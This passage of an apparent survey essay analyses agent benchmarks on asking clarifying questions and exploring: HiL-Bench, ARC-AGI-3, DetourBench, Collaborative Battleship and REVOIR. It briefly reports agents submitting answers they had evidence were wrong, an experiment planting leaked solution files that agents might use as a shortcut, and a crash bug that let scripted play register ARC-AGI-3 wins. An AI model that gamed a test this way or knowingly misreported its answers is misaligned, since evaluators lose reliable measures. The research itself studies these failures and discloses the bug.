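HiL-Bench scores the questions as well as the result. Recall is the share of a task's gaps that the agent asks about, and precision is the share of its questions that target a gap. Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$\text{Ask-F1}=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Suppose a task has five gaps and the agent finds four of them by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 4/50, or 8%. The ordinary average of the two is 44%, but Ask-F1, their harmonic mean, is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88, or 14.5%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower figure, so an agent can't get a good score by asking about everything.

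Ask-F1 can still produce odd rankings. An agent that asks one good question and misses the other four gaps has a precision of 100% and a recall of 20%, for an Ask-F1 of 33%. An agent that finds all five gaps with 50 questions gets 18%, although only this agent can pass the task. Whether 45 wasted questions are too many depends on how much they burden the colleague and how much harm a wrong answer would do, and Ask-F1 accounts for neither.

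### Scores by model and domain

The table gives each model's pass rate when it was given all the answers and when it had the question tool. The pass rate is the share of tasks the model solved in at least one of three attempts. The last three columns describe the model's questions.

| Model | Tasks | All answers supplied | With the tool | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
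| Claude Opus 4.6 | Database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Database | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Programming | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Programming | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
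| GPT-5.4 | Programming | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Programming | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |

The paper's text gives the best pass rates with the tool as 38% and 12%, but its longer table of ten models has the 39.3% and 9.4% shown here. If the floor is zero, Opus 4.6 closed about 43% of the gap between floor and ceiling on the database tasks and 14% on the programming tasks.

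Elfeki and colleagues attribute this collapse to poor judgement about when to ask. That is broadly right, but the all-or-nothing scoring makes the collapse look worse, because an agent can find most of the gaps and still have a low pass rate. An agent that finds each gap 61% of the time, independently of the others, finds all four gaps in a typical database task in only 14% of attempts. With three attempts, it would succeed at least once on about 36% of tasks, which is close to Opus's actual result.

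The number of questions helps explain the differences between models. GPT-5.3-Codex asked one question per database task. Each question can resolve only one gap, and the average task has four, so the model could resolve at most a quarter of them. On the programming tasks, Opus asked 4.7 questions, enough to cover the average of 3.6 gaps, but only about a quarter of those questions addressed a gap. The researchers suggest that programming gaps are harder to notice because models know so many common solutions that they always have a plausible default.

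These models are now old. In early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led the ranking on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page with a pass rate of 79.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3% and Grok 4.7 with 76.0%. Opus 4.6 has 38.3% in the same ranking but 24% in the paper for both domains combined, so the set-up has probably changed and the two sets of scores aren't comparable. The best pass rate in the ranking is about double that of Opus 4.6, and the newest agents evidently get most of the answers they need.

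It is less clear how selectively agents ask for missing information, because the pass rate ignores the number of questions. Two thirds of the tasks are public, so newer models may have been trained on some of them.

### How the older models failed

Elfeki and colleagues had a language model sort more than 3,600 failed attempts by cause. The two GPT models mostly failed by acting confidently on wrong beliefs. When a task asked for mentorship badges, GPT-5.4 dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge. In another task, the documentation stated that a column called "economic_resilience" did not exist in the production database, and GPT-5.4 used it anyway. Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed more gaps in the database tasks but asked about them too broadly, averaging 6.6 questions per task.

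Opus 4.6 explored at length, using up to five times as many tokens as the other models, but often didn't take the decisive step. In 45% of the failures where it pursued the wrong goal or invented information, it had clear evidence that its answer was wrong but submitted it anyway. The researchers conclude that it can detect uncertainty but doesn't act on it.

The evidence for that is weaker than it sounds. The 45% is nine failures out of 20, from the condition in which Opus had no tool for asking questions. With the tool, the count was eight out of 20, compared with 12 out of 34 for GPT-5.3-Codex and 11 out of 35 for Gemini. Opus does seem to have been the only model that said outright that a task was infeasible.

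At least one model fails many of the tasks because it seldom asks questions unless told to. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) ran the tasks in commercial coding tools. With the default settings, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 passed 7% of them and asked an average of 0.5 questions. When told that it "MUST ask" and would fail otherwise, it passed 53% and asked an average of 4.7. Under the same instruction, Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.7 asked only about one more question than before and passed 12%.

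### Training a model to ask

Elfeki and colleagues also trained Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning. Ask-F1 gives too little guidance during an attempt, so they used a simpler reward instead. Each question that targets a gap adds 0.3, and each irrelevant or repeated question subtracts 0.1. At the end, the model also receives a reward equal to the share of gaps it found. In a task with four gaps, finding a new one is therefore worth 0.55, and asking a question raises the expected reward if it has a better than 15% chance of finding one. The reward doesn't depend on whether the model solves the task.

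Elfeki and colleagues report that training the model on 120 database tasks raised its Ask-F1 on other database tasks from 18% to 46% and its pass rate from 11% to 24%. Training on programming tasks raised Ask-F1 on that type of task from 4% to 21% and the pass rate from 1% to 7%. Precision and recall both improved, so the gains in Ask-F1 did not come only from asking more questions. The gains in pass rate are uncertain because each evaluation used only 30 tasks, and an increase from 11% to 24% amounts to about four of them.

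The training also carried over between the two kinds of task. A model trained only on programming tasks apparently reached an Ask-F1 of 30% on the database tasks, and one trained only on database tasks reached 12% on programming. The researchers take this as evidence that the models learned to detect uncertainty they could not resolve alone.

That is plausible, but a cruder habit would also carry over. Every training task had three to five gaps, so the model could have learned to look for about four specific things to ask about, whether or not it was uncertain. Testing it on tasks with no gaps would help to tell these explanations apart.

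### Are irrelevant questions bad questions?

The reply "irrelevant question" means only that the tool found no match for the question on the annotators' list. Measured against human judgments, the tool recognised 91% of relevant questions, so it rejects about one in eleven. An agent could reasonably take such a rejection to mean its assumption was fine.

Other rejections follow from the rules. If a question covers two gaps, the tool answers at most one of them, and it rejects questions that name a topic without isolating the missing detail. A helpful colleague would answer both parts, and might respond to "how do you usually define these terms?" with what the agent needed. The strictness helps prevent vague questions from revealing too much, as when ChatShop's shopper gave away two requirements at once, but it can also penalise questions that would work well with people.

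The tool also gives no credit for checking an assumption that turns out to be correct. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer for different kinds of users, 53% of the agents' 609 questions were about a requirement the user had already stated, and only 24% were about one the user had left out. When users asked to review an action before it went ahead, the agents asked a question in 78% of cases, mostly to confirm. HiL-Bench's tool would presumably reject such a confirmation as irrelevant, even though the agent was doing what the user wanted.

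Still, many rejected questions probably deserve rejection. *Ambig-DS* (2026), a test of data-science agents, includes some fully specified tasks, which require no questions. Most of the questions agents asked on these tasks were about style, asked for information already in the prompt or data, or sought advice beyond the task.

### Tasks that always have gaps

Trinh and colleagues argue that almost all real engineering problems are underspecified. They may be right, but many omissions don't matter. *LHAW* (2026) removed details from agents' tasks and ran the tasks to see the effect. In one set of 100 altered tasks, chosen to be representative, the missing details were critical to success in 31 and their absence led to differing results in 34. Agents succeeded at the other 35 without the missing details.

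Every HiL-Bench task omits facts, all of which the agent needs. An agent that assumes from the outset that three to five facts are missing, and that none of them is in the files, will always be right. Trinh and colleagues found that Claude Code did better when they told it not to rely on answers implied by the code. This instruction suits HiL-Bench, where the annotators made sure that the code never contains the answer, but in an ordinary project it would lead the agent to ask questions it could have answered by reading the code.

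Other tests vary what information is missing. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), half of the tasks have nothing missing, so an agent can also go wrong by asking. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a phone, mixes details the agent can work out from the user's history with details known only to the user. With default settings, even the best agent asked for just 44.3% of the details known only to the user.

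Complete tasks, which require no questions, matter most for judging instructions and training that make agents ask more. In *Ambig-DS*, a prompt that encouraged questions led agents to ask often on both ambiguous and complete tasks. A more cautious prompt reduced needless questions, but also many necessary ones. Codex may also have become more likely to ask on complete tasks when it went from 7% to 53% under the "MUST ask" instruction, but HiL-Bench has no complete tasks to test this.

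## Exploration with no one to ask

An agent in HiL-Bench can ask a colleague questions, but one looking for the highest point of an unknown curve, or playing a game whose rules nobody has explained, has to learn by acting. These tests need no simulated user, who might give the answer away or misunderstand a question. But a success rate doesn't show whether an agent found useful information and failed to use it.

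### Searches with traps

JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Explore*, gave language models three kinds of search problem and a budget of 36 to 60 queries. A model's score is the best result it finds divided by the best possible result. Each problem contains a trap, a mediocre solution that is easy to find early.

- **HillSearch** hides a curve over the numbers from 0 to 10. The model names a point and learns the height there. Seven hills are at most 5 high, and one narrow peak reaches 20.
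- **TreeSearch** hides a reward at each of 772 points on a branching tree, and the model can query only points next to those it has visited. Some branches start with high rewards but soon level off, while the best ones start low and rise steadily.
- **MaxSatSearch** has 15 on/off switches and 120 hidden conditions. The model proposes a setting for all the switches and learns how many conditions it meets. Eighty of the conditions are copies of a single one, which requires four particular switches to be right.

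For comparison, the researchers wrote a program of a few lines for each task. The HillSearch program spends 80% of its queries on points spread over the whole range and the rest near the best point found so far. The TreeSearch program picks its next point at random but favours those that follow a high reward. The MaxSatSearch program tries random settings for half the budget, then changes one switch at a time in the best setting found. The table shows scores with 48 queries.

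| Searcher | HillSearch | TreeSearch | MaxSatSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple program | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5 mini, minimal reasoning | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium reasoning | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.27 | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.45 |

None of the ten model set-ups beat the simple program on any of the three problems. Most would have done better on MaxSatSearch by guessing at random. A random setting gets the four decisive switches right one time in 16, so 48 random settings would get them right at least once in about 95% of runs and average a score of at least 0.64. Seven of the ten set-ups scored less than that.

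The models mostly stopped exploring too early. In one failed HillSearch run, Qwen2.5-7B explored for six queries and spent the other 42 near low hills. In TreeSearch it followed a branch to the end even if the rewards were poor, and in MaxSatSearch it changed only a few switches at a time.

The comparison somewhat favours the programs, because the people who wrote them also designed the traps. Spreading most of the queries over the whole range is right for a curve with one narrow peak, but it wastes queries on a curve with broad hills. The models are also old, and GPT-5 ran with hardly any reasoning. More reasoning may not help, though, since GPT-5 mini did worse with it.

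One remedy was to split the 48 queries among up to four separate attempts and keep the best result. JafariRaviz and colleagues prove that this can't beat the best possible single search, which could make the same 48 queries, but four attempts of 12 queries raised GPT-5's TreeSearch score from 0.63 to 0.94. Suppose 12 queries succeed 15% of the time and 48 queries only 30%, because the model usually commits to an approach early. The chance that at least one of four separate 12-query attempts succeeds would be 1 − 0.85<sup>4</sup>, or 48%. Splitting didn't always help. GPT-5's MaxSatSearch score fell from 0.78 to 0.76 with four attempts, and Qwen3-4B gained nothing on TreeSearch, where it was already doing well.

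The researchers also replaced Qwen2.5-7B's growing transcript with a summary at regular intervals. With six summaries, its HillSearch score rose from 0.33 to 0.62. They suggest a long history misleads the model. But the summary also listed the stretches of the curve the model had not searched and prompted the model to consider whether it was stuck, so some of the gain probably came from telling it where to look.

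### Finding information and using it

A model succeeds in HillSearch once it finds the peak, but in most work an agent must also recognise that what it has found is useful. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* by planting complete solutions where agents would see them. In Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, they put a file called "solution.sh" in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, where agents handle email, notes and payments through simulated apps, they added a command to the help text, with a note that it "returns the complete solution to this task".

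They recorded separately whether the solution appeared in the agent's context and whether the agent then opened, ran or called it. The last two columns give the success rates on the original tasks and on the same tasks with the solution planted.

| Benchmark | Agent's model | Solution appeared | Agent used it | Success, original | Success, solution planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | gpt-oss-120b | 81.2% | 37.1% | 44.5% | 55.9% |
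| Terminal-Bench | GLM-4.7 | 78.6% | 49.9% | 44.6% | 62.0% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command A Reasoning | 79.7% | 50.3% | 28.0% | 45.1% |
| AppWorld | gpt-oss-120b | 97.5% | 0.5% | 40.5% | 43.1% |
| AppWorld | GLM-4.7 | 100.0% | 0.3% | 63.3% | 62.3% |
| AppWorld | Command A Reasoning | 90.8% | 6.3% | 34.7% | 34.5% |

Agents in AppWorld found the solutions in more than 90% of runs, though someone who saw only their success rates would probably conclude that they had never found them. Failing to find information and failing to use it need different remedies, so they need separate measures. The chance that an agent uses a piece of information is the chance that it finds it multiplied by the chance that it uses it once found. For gpt-oss-120b on Terminal-Bench, that is roughly 0.81 × 0.46 = 0.37. If the agent always found the file, it would use it in about 46% of runs instead of 37%. In AppWorld,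 better searching would gain it almost nothing. Agents in EComAgentBench had a milder form of the same problem with customer profiles.

"Found" here means only that the text appeared in front of the agent. Engländer and colleagues used a language model as a judge to read what the agents wrote in the three turns after each appearance. When gpt-oss-120b did not use the AppWorld command, it never mentioned it in 78% of cases and mentioned it but moved on in 21%. The judge found no case in which an agent suspected a trap.

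A model's written reasoning may leave things out, so it can't prove that the agents overlooked the solution, but a second experiment makes this more likely. When the file first appeared on Terminal-Bench, the researchers sent gpt-oss-120b a message asking whether anything it had seen might be relevant. This raised use of the file from 37% to 53%. An explicit instruction to find and run the file raised it to 95%, so the agent was able to use the file. Among runs in which the file appeared, raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high also increased use from 18% to 46%.

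On Terminal-Bench, GLM-4.7 and Command A Reasoning used the planted solution file in about 63% of the runs in which they saw it, so the paper goes too far in claiming that even under the best settings, agents ignore the solutions they find in most runs. Its claim that whatever makes agents more curious also makes them better at ordinary tasks is also too broad. This held for prompts, and an instruction to investigate every file gave the best results for both curiosity and task performance. But a file-editing tool made agents more successful at repairing software in SWE-Bench Verified and less likely to open the planted file.

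An agent may also have a good reason to leave such a file alone. If it suspects that it is being tested, it could see "solution.sh" as a leaked answer and using it as cheating. At most 5% of these agents said they preferred their own approach, but if a newer model rarely uses the file, the reason could be scruples rather than inattention.

*What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measures more directly what agents have learned. Its method, Task2Quiz, has an agent attempt tasks in a text game and then answer questions about the game's rooms, keys and containers. GPT-5.1 completed 69% of the tasks and answered 50% of the questions correctly. Qwen3-32B completed only 34% of the tasks but answered 59% of the questions correctly.

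The worse player's higher score on questions about its world may reflect the scoring rather than better knowledge. If an agent never went where it could have learned the answer, the correct response is that it can't know. An agent that explores less therefore faces more questions of this kind, and could score well by admitting ignorance. The breakdown by type of question is more informative. GPT-5.1 correctly answered 63% of questions about where objects were, but only 36% of questions about their properties, such as whether a box was locked. An agent can see where a box is by walking into the room, but has to try the lid to learn whether it is locked.

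### Games without rules

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, consists of small puzzle games that come without instructions. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. It has to work out what the actions do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists four abilities that the games test: exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning.

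The score for each level depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people who were also new to the game:

$$\text{level score}=\min\left(\frac{\text{median human actions}}{\text{agent's actions}},\;1.15\right)^{2}$$

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the median person earns a quarter of the marks, so an exploratory action lowers the score unless it saves at least one later action. In WebShop, by contrast, an agent could read 50 product pages without penalty.

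*Explore Before You Solve* (Liew, May 2026) claims that all 25 public games are "reachable through non-intelligent strategies". According to the paper, ten take a single blind action, five take a single action once the agent has seen that action's effect, and eight take one action repeated 50 to 200 times. Of the last two, one takes at least 30 presses of the same key and the other takes varied exploration.

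"Reachable" means that the software reported a win. In 18 games, Liew triggered this report by sending a click without coordinates. The click crashed the game, and the library that runs it recorded the crash as a win. Liew describes this as a vulnerability, not a legitimate solution, and counts the one-action wins separately.

The same fault probably explains many of those too. One game that supposedly needs a single well-chosen action, cd82, has six levels, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Liew also ran an agent that took 200 random steps in each of the 25 games, and it won none. If one ordinary action were enough to win ten of them, the random agent should have won some. In four separate runs of FT09, the game that Liew's own agent won most reliably, the log contains an error just before the win.

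The repeated actions are doubtful too. People needed between 350 and 1,843 actions to complete those eight games, so it is hard to see how 50 to 200 presses of one key could complete every level. Even if the wins are genuine, Liew had to find out which key to press and for how long, and an agent would have to spend actions doing the same. Liew also classifies six of the games as requiring the agent to look at what its actions do or try a variety of them, which is exploration. The paper therefore exposes a serious bug but gives little reason to think the games are trivial. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in July, scored only 13.33% on the public set.

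Liew regards the 55 private games as the real test but did not analyse them. Keeping games private prevents developers from looking up winning moves or tuning an agent to those particular games. It doesn't fix a faulty library or stop brute force. Liew's competition entry uses no language model while it plays. It tries out sequences of actions in advance, stores those that win and then performs them. It scored 30% on the competition's public leaderboard, which is based on some of the hidden games. If the trial runs don't count as actions, the program can explore without penalty.

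Scores have since risen so far that the dispute matters less. On ARC Prize's unpublished semi-private games, the best verified score was 0.51% in March and 7.78% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored up to 99.9% and used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports a score of 100% for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The best agents can evidently explore an unfamiliar game efficiently, and ARC-AGI-3 no longer distinguishes between them.

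These scores depend heavily on the software around the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at maximum reasoning effort with ARC Prize's standard set-up, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 98.6% at the same effort with a set-up that preserves its reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. Since the model and the games were the same, much of the difference presumably came from remembering what earlier actions had revealed. OpenAI had tripled GPT-5.6's score with the same kind of change, and NVIDIA (2026) reports that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%.

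Good record-keeping also helps weaker models. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent, built on an open model, that tests its guesses about a game in short bursts of actions. It records confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files that remain available when its context is full. Running offline on a single graphics card, it scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard.

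### Counting unnecessary actions

ARC-AGI-3 compares agents with people, who may explore inefficiently themselves. *DetourBench* (2026) instead calculates the smallest number of actions that could solve each task. Its 25 main tasks involve following records and carrying out procedures in areas such as software, banking and customs. Opening a record or performing a step counts as one action. The agent can go straight to any record it has discovered, so the number of possible situations is small enough for a program to search them all.

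The researchers divide the minimum number of actions a task needs by the number a successful agent took, and call the result attainment. One task, about whether a piece of software complies with a policy, needs at least 15 actions. All five models solved it in all three attempts. Claude Opus 5 took 17.0 actions on average, for an attainment of 0.88, and GLM-5.2 took 21.7, for 0.69. Neither repeated an action or made an invalid one. GLM-5.2 spent the extra actions on unrelated software components, fixes that had already been rejected, and release notes. The two models would have scored the same on success rate and on a count of repeated steps.

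| Model | Success rate | Attainment when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.0% | 0.890 |
| Kimi K3 | 92.0% | 0.861 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.3% | 0.803 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 60.0% | 0.806 |
| GLM-5.2 | 58.7% | 0.836 |

GLM-5.2 succeeded least often but wasted fewer actions than DeepSeek or Qwen when it did succeed. It also wasted fewer than both on the 13 tasks that every model solved at least once, so the difference is not just because it solved easier tasks.

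The same calculation shows how far each failed agent was from the goal. Of the 99 that failed, 95 ran out of actions, and half of these were within three actions of success. Two others chose to stop when they were one action short, and the remaining two made a wrong decision they couldn't reverse. Most failures therefore came from spending too many actions elsewhere.

However, *DetourBench* used only one budget, 1.5 times the minimum. A larger budget would probably have turned many of the failures into slow successes. The choice of budget can even change which agent scores higher, which a test with a single budget could miss. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found that agents trained by reinforcement learning clearly beat their untrained versions when they had plenty of turns. With few turns, the advantage shrank,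 and on some tasks it reversed. The trained agents were better at recovering from mistakes but not at choosing each next step.

An agent can explore well and still have an attainment below 1. The program that finds the minimum has all the information in advance, including which of several similar records is the right one. An agent that opens two plausible records before the correct one may have made the best choice each time, given the information it had. To distinguish bad luck from poor choices, the researchers would need to know how many actions an ideal agent would take without that advance information.

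A further experiment, on 40 separate problems, gives better evidence that the agents fail to explore. The problems seem to ask which legal provisions applied on a particular date, and the agent could open a view of the law as of that date. Each problem was run with and without a sentence naming this view, which was available in both versions. Without the sentence, the four models' use of the view fell by 63 percentage points on average, and their success rate fell by 41 points. Claude Opus 4.8 opened the view in 77% of attempts with the sentence and in 2% without it.

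When the sentence was missing, the agents read about three more irrelevant provisions per attempt, so they explored more but still missed the source they needed. Even when an agent solved the same problem with and without the sentence, its attainment was lower without it, at 0.64 compared with 0.76.

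## Asking compared with a rational standard: Collaborative Battleship and REVOIR

A fairer standard than the all-knowing program in *DetourBench* is the best choice someone could make with only the agent's information. Researchers can calculate that choice if they can list the remaining possibilities and work out how each answer would narrow them.

Counting an agent's questions is a poor substitute for measuring how informative they are. In one version of the game Battleship, people asked 8.2 questions per game and GPT-5 asked 8.0, but each of GPT-5's questions yielded about a third more information than a person's. GPT-4o asked 14 questions per game and scored far below people and GPT-5.

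### A game with computable questions

*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) turns Battleship into a game for two partners, called Collaborative Battleship. Four ships, each two to five squares long, are hidden on an 8-by-8 grid. The Captain starts with a blank grid and on each turn either shoots at a square or asks a question. The Spotter sees all the ships but may answer only yes or no, because otherwise the Captain could ask for the coordinates of every ship. The Captain has 40 shots and 15 questions. The researchers recorded 126 games among 42 people, then had language models play on the same 18 boards.

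To work out how informative a question is, a language model first rewrites it as a short Python program that can answer it for any board. There are about a billion possible boards, so the researchers draw a sample that fits what the Captain has seen so far and run the program on each one. If the program answers yes on a share *p* of the sample, weighted by how well each board fits the earlier answers, the expected information gain is

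$$\mathrm{EIG}=H\bigl(\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\,p\bigr)-H(\varepsilon)$$

Here *H(x)* is the uncertainty, in bits, about an event with probability *x*, and *ε* is the chance that the Spotter's answer is wrong. The gain is largest when yes and no are equally likely. Grand and colleagues set *ε* at 0.1, so no question can gain more than 0.53 bits. Because any answer may be wrong, it never rules a board out. The program multiplies the weight of each board that fits the answer by 0.9 and the weight of every other board by 0.1, then rescales all the weights.

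The translation into code can go wrong. Two of the paper's seven sample programs answer a different question from the one the Captain asked. The program for a question about row E checks column 5, and the program for "is it in either row c or e?" checks only whether any horizontal ship is still hidden. In such cases the formula measures the information in the wrong question. But the researchers chose these samples to illustrate awkward wordings, and GPT-5 answered 94% of the human players' questions correctly by this method.

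To illustrate the calculation on a smaller board, suppose a single two-square ship lies somewhere on a 3-by-3 grid and the Spotter always answers correctly. The ship has 12 possible positions, six horizontal and six vertical.

| Question | Positions that give "yes" | Information gain | Chance that the next shot hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.33 |
| Is the ship horizontal? | 6 of 12 | 1 bit | 0.33 |
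| Does it cover the centre? | 4 of 12 | 0.92 bits | 0.50 |
| Does it cover the top left corner? | 2 of 12 | 0.65 bits | 0.50 |

Without a question, the best shot is the centre, which four of the 12 positions cover. Asking about the ship's orientation gives the most information of any question in the table, but it doesn't improve the next shot. If the Captain learns that the ship is horizontal, six positions remain and the centre is in two of them, so the chance of a hit is still one in three. Asking about the centre gives the least information, but a "yes" makes the next shot certain to hit. A "no" leaves eight positions around the edge, and any edge square is in two of them. The average chance of a hit is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/4, or one half, and no other question in the table does better.

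### People, models and three aids

Grand and colleagues gave the models three kinds of help. For questions, the model wrote up to ten candidates and a program picked the one with the highest information gain. For shots, a program fired at the square most likely to contain a ship. For timing, the Captain asked a question only if the chance of a hit after the answer, multiplied by 0.95, was greater than the current chance of a hit.

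The targeting score combines the share of shots that hit with the share of ship squares found, using the harmonic mean as Ask-F1 does.

| Captain | Questions per game | Bits per question | Targeting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 8.2 | 0.351 | 0.615 |
| Program that never asks | 0 | – | 0.614 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 14.9 | 0.242 | 0.367 |
| Llama-4-Scout, computed questions | 14.8 | 0.469 | 0.393 |
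| Llama-4-Scout, computed shots | 14.3 | 0.266 | 0.685 |
| Llama-4-Scout, both | 13.9 | 0.479 | 0.741 |
| Llama-4-Scout, both and computed timing | 15.0 | 0.490 | 0.764 |
| GPT-4o | 14.1 | 0.296 | 0.450 |
| GPT-4o, all three aids | 15.0 | 0.513 | 0.782 |
| GPT-5 | 8.0 | 0.470 | 0.716 |
| GPT-5, computed questions and shots | 7.2 | 0.499 | 0.722 |

Better questions alone barely helped. Llama-4-Scout's score rose by only 0.026 when the information in each of its questions nearly doubled, but by 0.318 when its shots were computed, even with its own mediocre questions. A rough estimate, multiplying the number of questions by the bits per question, suggests why. GPT-4o's questions carried about 4.2 bits per game, more than GPT-5's 3.8, but GPT-4o could not turn the answers into good shots.

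The program that never asks questions is a useful baseline because it shoots as well as possible without them. It scored 0.614. With a program handling the shots, Llama-4-Scout's own questions raised the score by 0.071. Better questions added a further 0.056, and better timing added 0.023. The unaided model tended to use up its questions at the start, before it had taken any shots that could guide what it asked.

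People scored no better than the program that never asks questions. Their questions still had some value, because a person cannot consider a billion boards before each shot, and pairs who asked more questions tended to score higher.

Grand and colleagues observe that people and GPT-5, the stronger players, asked fewer questions than the weaker models. Questions carry no penalty up to the limit of 15, so by Good's theorem an ideal Captain has no reason to leave any unused, and the two best Captains in the table used nearly all of them. The observation therefore doesn't show that asking less is better. People who stopped at eight may have been saving effort, which isn't counted in the score. GPT-5 also left almost half its questions unused. The researchers could not afford to test it with the timing rule, so nobody knows how much those questions would have helped it.

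With all three aids, Llama-4-Scout beat people in 82% of same-board comparisons and GPT-5 in 67%, at about 1% of GPT-5's cost. Computed questions and moves also raised its success rate in the game *Guess Who?* from 30% to 72%. All these models are now old. The larger obstacle to using the method elsewhere is that it needs a hand-written program to generate possible boards, and no such program exists for what a shopper might want.

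### REVOIR: the same calculation with guessed intentions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues replace the board generator with a language model's guesses. Their method, REVOIR, needs no training and goes through four steps before each move:

1. The model proposes several things the user might mean, five in the question-answering tests, and scores how well each fits the conversation. The scores, scaled to add up to one, serve as probabilities.
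2. It writes candidate questions and simulates the answer that a user with each intention would give.
3. For each simulated answer it updates the probabilities, drafts the action it would then take and scores that action against every intention.
4. It subtracts the cost to the user and compares the best question with acting at once.

In the notation of the earlier formula, REVOIR asks question *q* if VoI(*q*) > *C(q)*, where *C(q)* is the cost of reading the question and writing the answer. In the question-answering tests, this cost is zero for messages up to a word limit, for example 100 words for the agent and 50 for the user, and then rises to 1 at twice the limit.

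One of the paper's sample questions is "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?" Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.7 to the 1947 film and 0.3 to the 1994 remake. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and asking a question and getting a reply subtracts 0.1 from the score. If the agent answers "Edmund Gwenn" immediately, its expected score is 0.7. If it first asks which film the user means, its expected score is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so it should ask.

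If the user can reply "no, the remake" and let the agent try again, with the same 0.1 deduction as for a question, answering at once is worth 0.7 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.97. The agent should not ask in this case, because a question takes up the user's time in every conversation and a correction does so only when the guess was wrong. Asking becomes better again if a correction deducts more than a third of a point, as it might when the user has to return a parcel.

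REVOIR's questions followed this pattern in tests with Llama-3.1-8B. With word limits of 200 and 100, it asked 4.0 questions per conversation when its answer was final. When the user could correct it, it asked 1.7 and received 1.3 corrections. A variant that maximises information gain asked 5.3 questions when its answer was final and 5.7 when the user could correct it, since a possible correction doesn't reduce its uncertainty beforehand. Allowing corrections didn't always save effort overall. At the tightest word limits, REVOIR's questions fell from 1.9 to 1.0, but questions and corrections together came to 2.2.

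The answers were not much better. When users could make corrections, REVOIR's best run scored 0.569 for correctness. This closed 60% of the gap between the score without clarification (0.495) and a rough ceiling, the score of an agent that saw the reference answer (0.619). Ordinary ReAct closed 58% of the gap and the information-gain variant 66%. REVOIR needed 3.6 questions and corrections, ReAct 5.1 and the information-gain variant 6.9. With this small model, then, REVOIR mostly saved the user effort. With GPT-5.4-mini and a larger Llama model, it also scored highest for correctness.

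Besides asking or guessing, a model can give an answer that suits every intention, like the two-plug cable, so that it doesn't need to ask. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite often listed every version of the film and who played Santa in each, and with some reasoning its direct answers beat all the interactive methods the researchers tried on it. The scoring did not penalise length, so it could not show whether users would have preferred a short question to a long list.

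### Hidden preferences in the kitchen

In ADAPT, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, an agent prepares meals for a user with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. REVOIR satisfied 58.8% of the preferences of users whose profiles it had seen as examples, and 56.0% for new users. A policy that other researchers had trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. An agent that always asked did about six points worse than REVOIR.

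Part of REVOIR's lead came from the examples. Without them it satisfied 51.5% and 49.5%, about the same as the agent that always asked, but it asked one eleventh as many questions. It also did substantially better when it tracked each preference separately than when it guessed at whole sets of them. The comparison with the trained policy therefore reflects the examples and the preference tracking as well as the rule for when to ask.

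REVOIR was also handicapped by having to ask all its questions before it started cooking, while the other agents could ask along the way. The penalty was only 0.0005 per question, so a question was worth asking if it was expected to raise satisfaction by more than 0.05 percentage points. REVOIR must have stopped because it estimated that further questions would help very little, yet more than 40% of the preferences remained unmet. Either it overlooked questions that would have helped, or it learned the user's preferences but failed to satisfy them, and the satisfaction rate doesn't show which.

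### More reasoning, fewer questions

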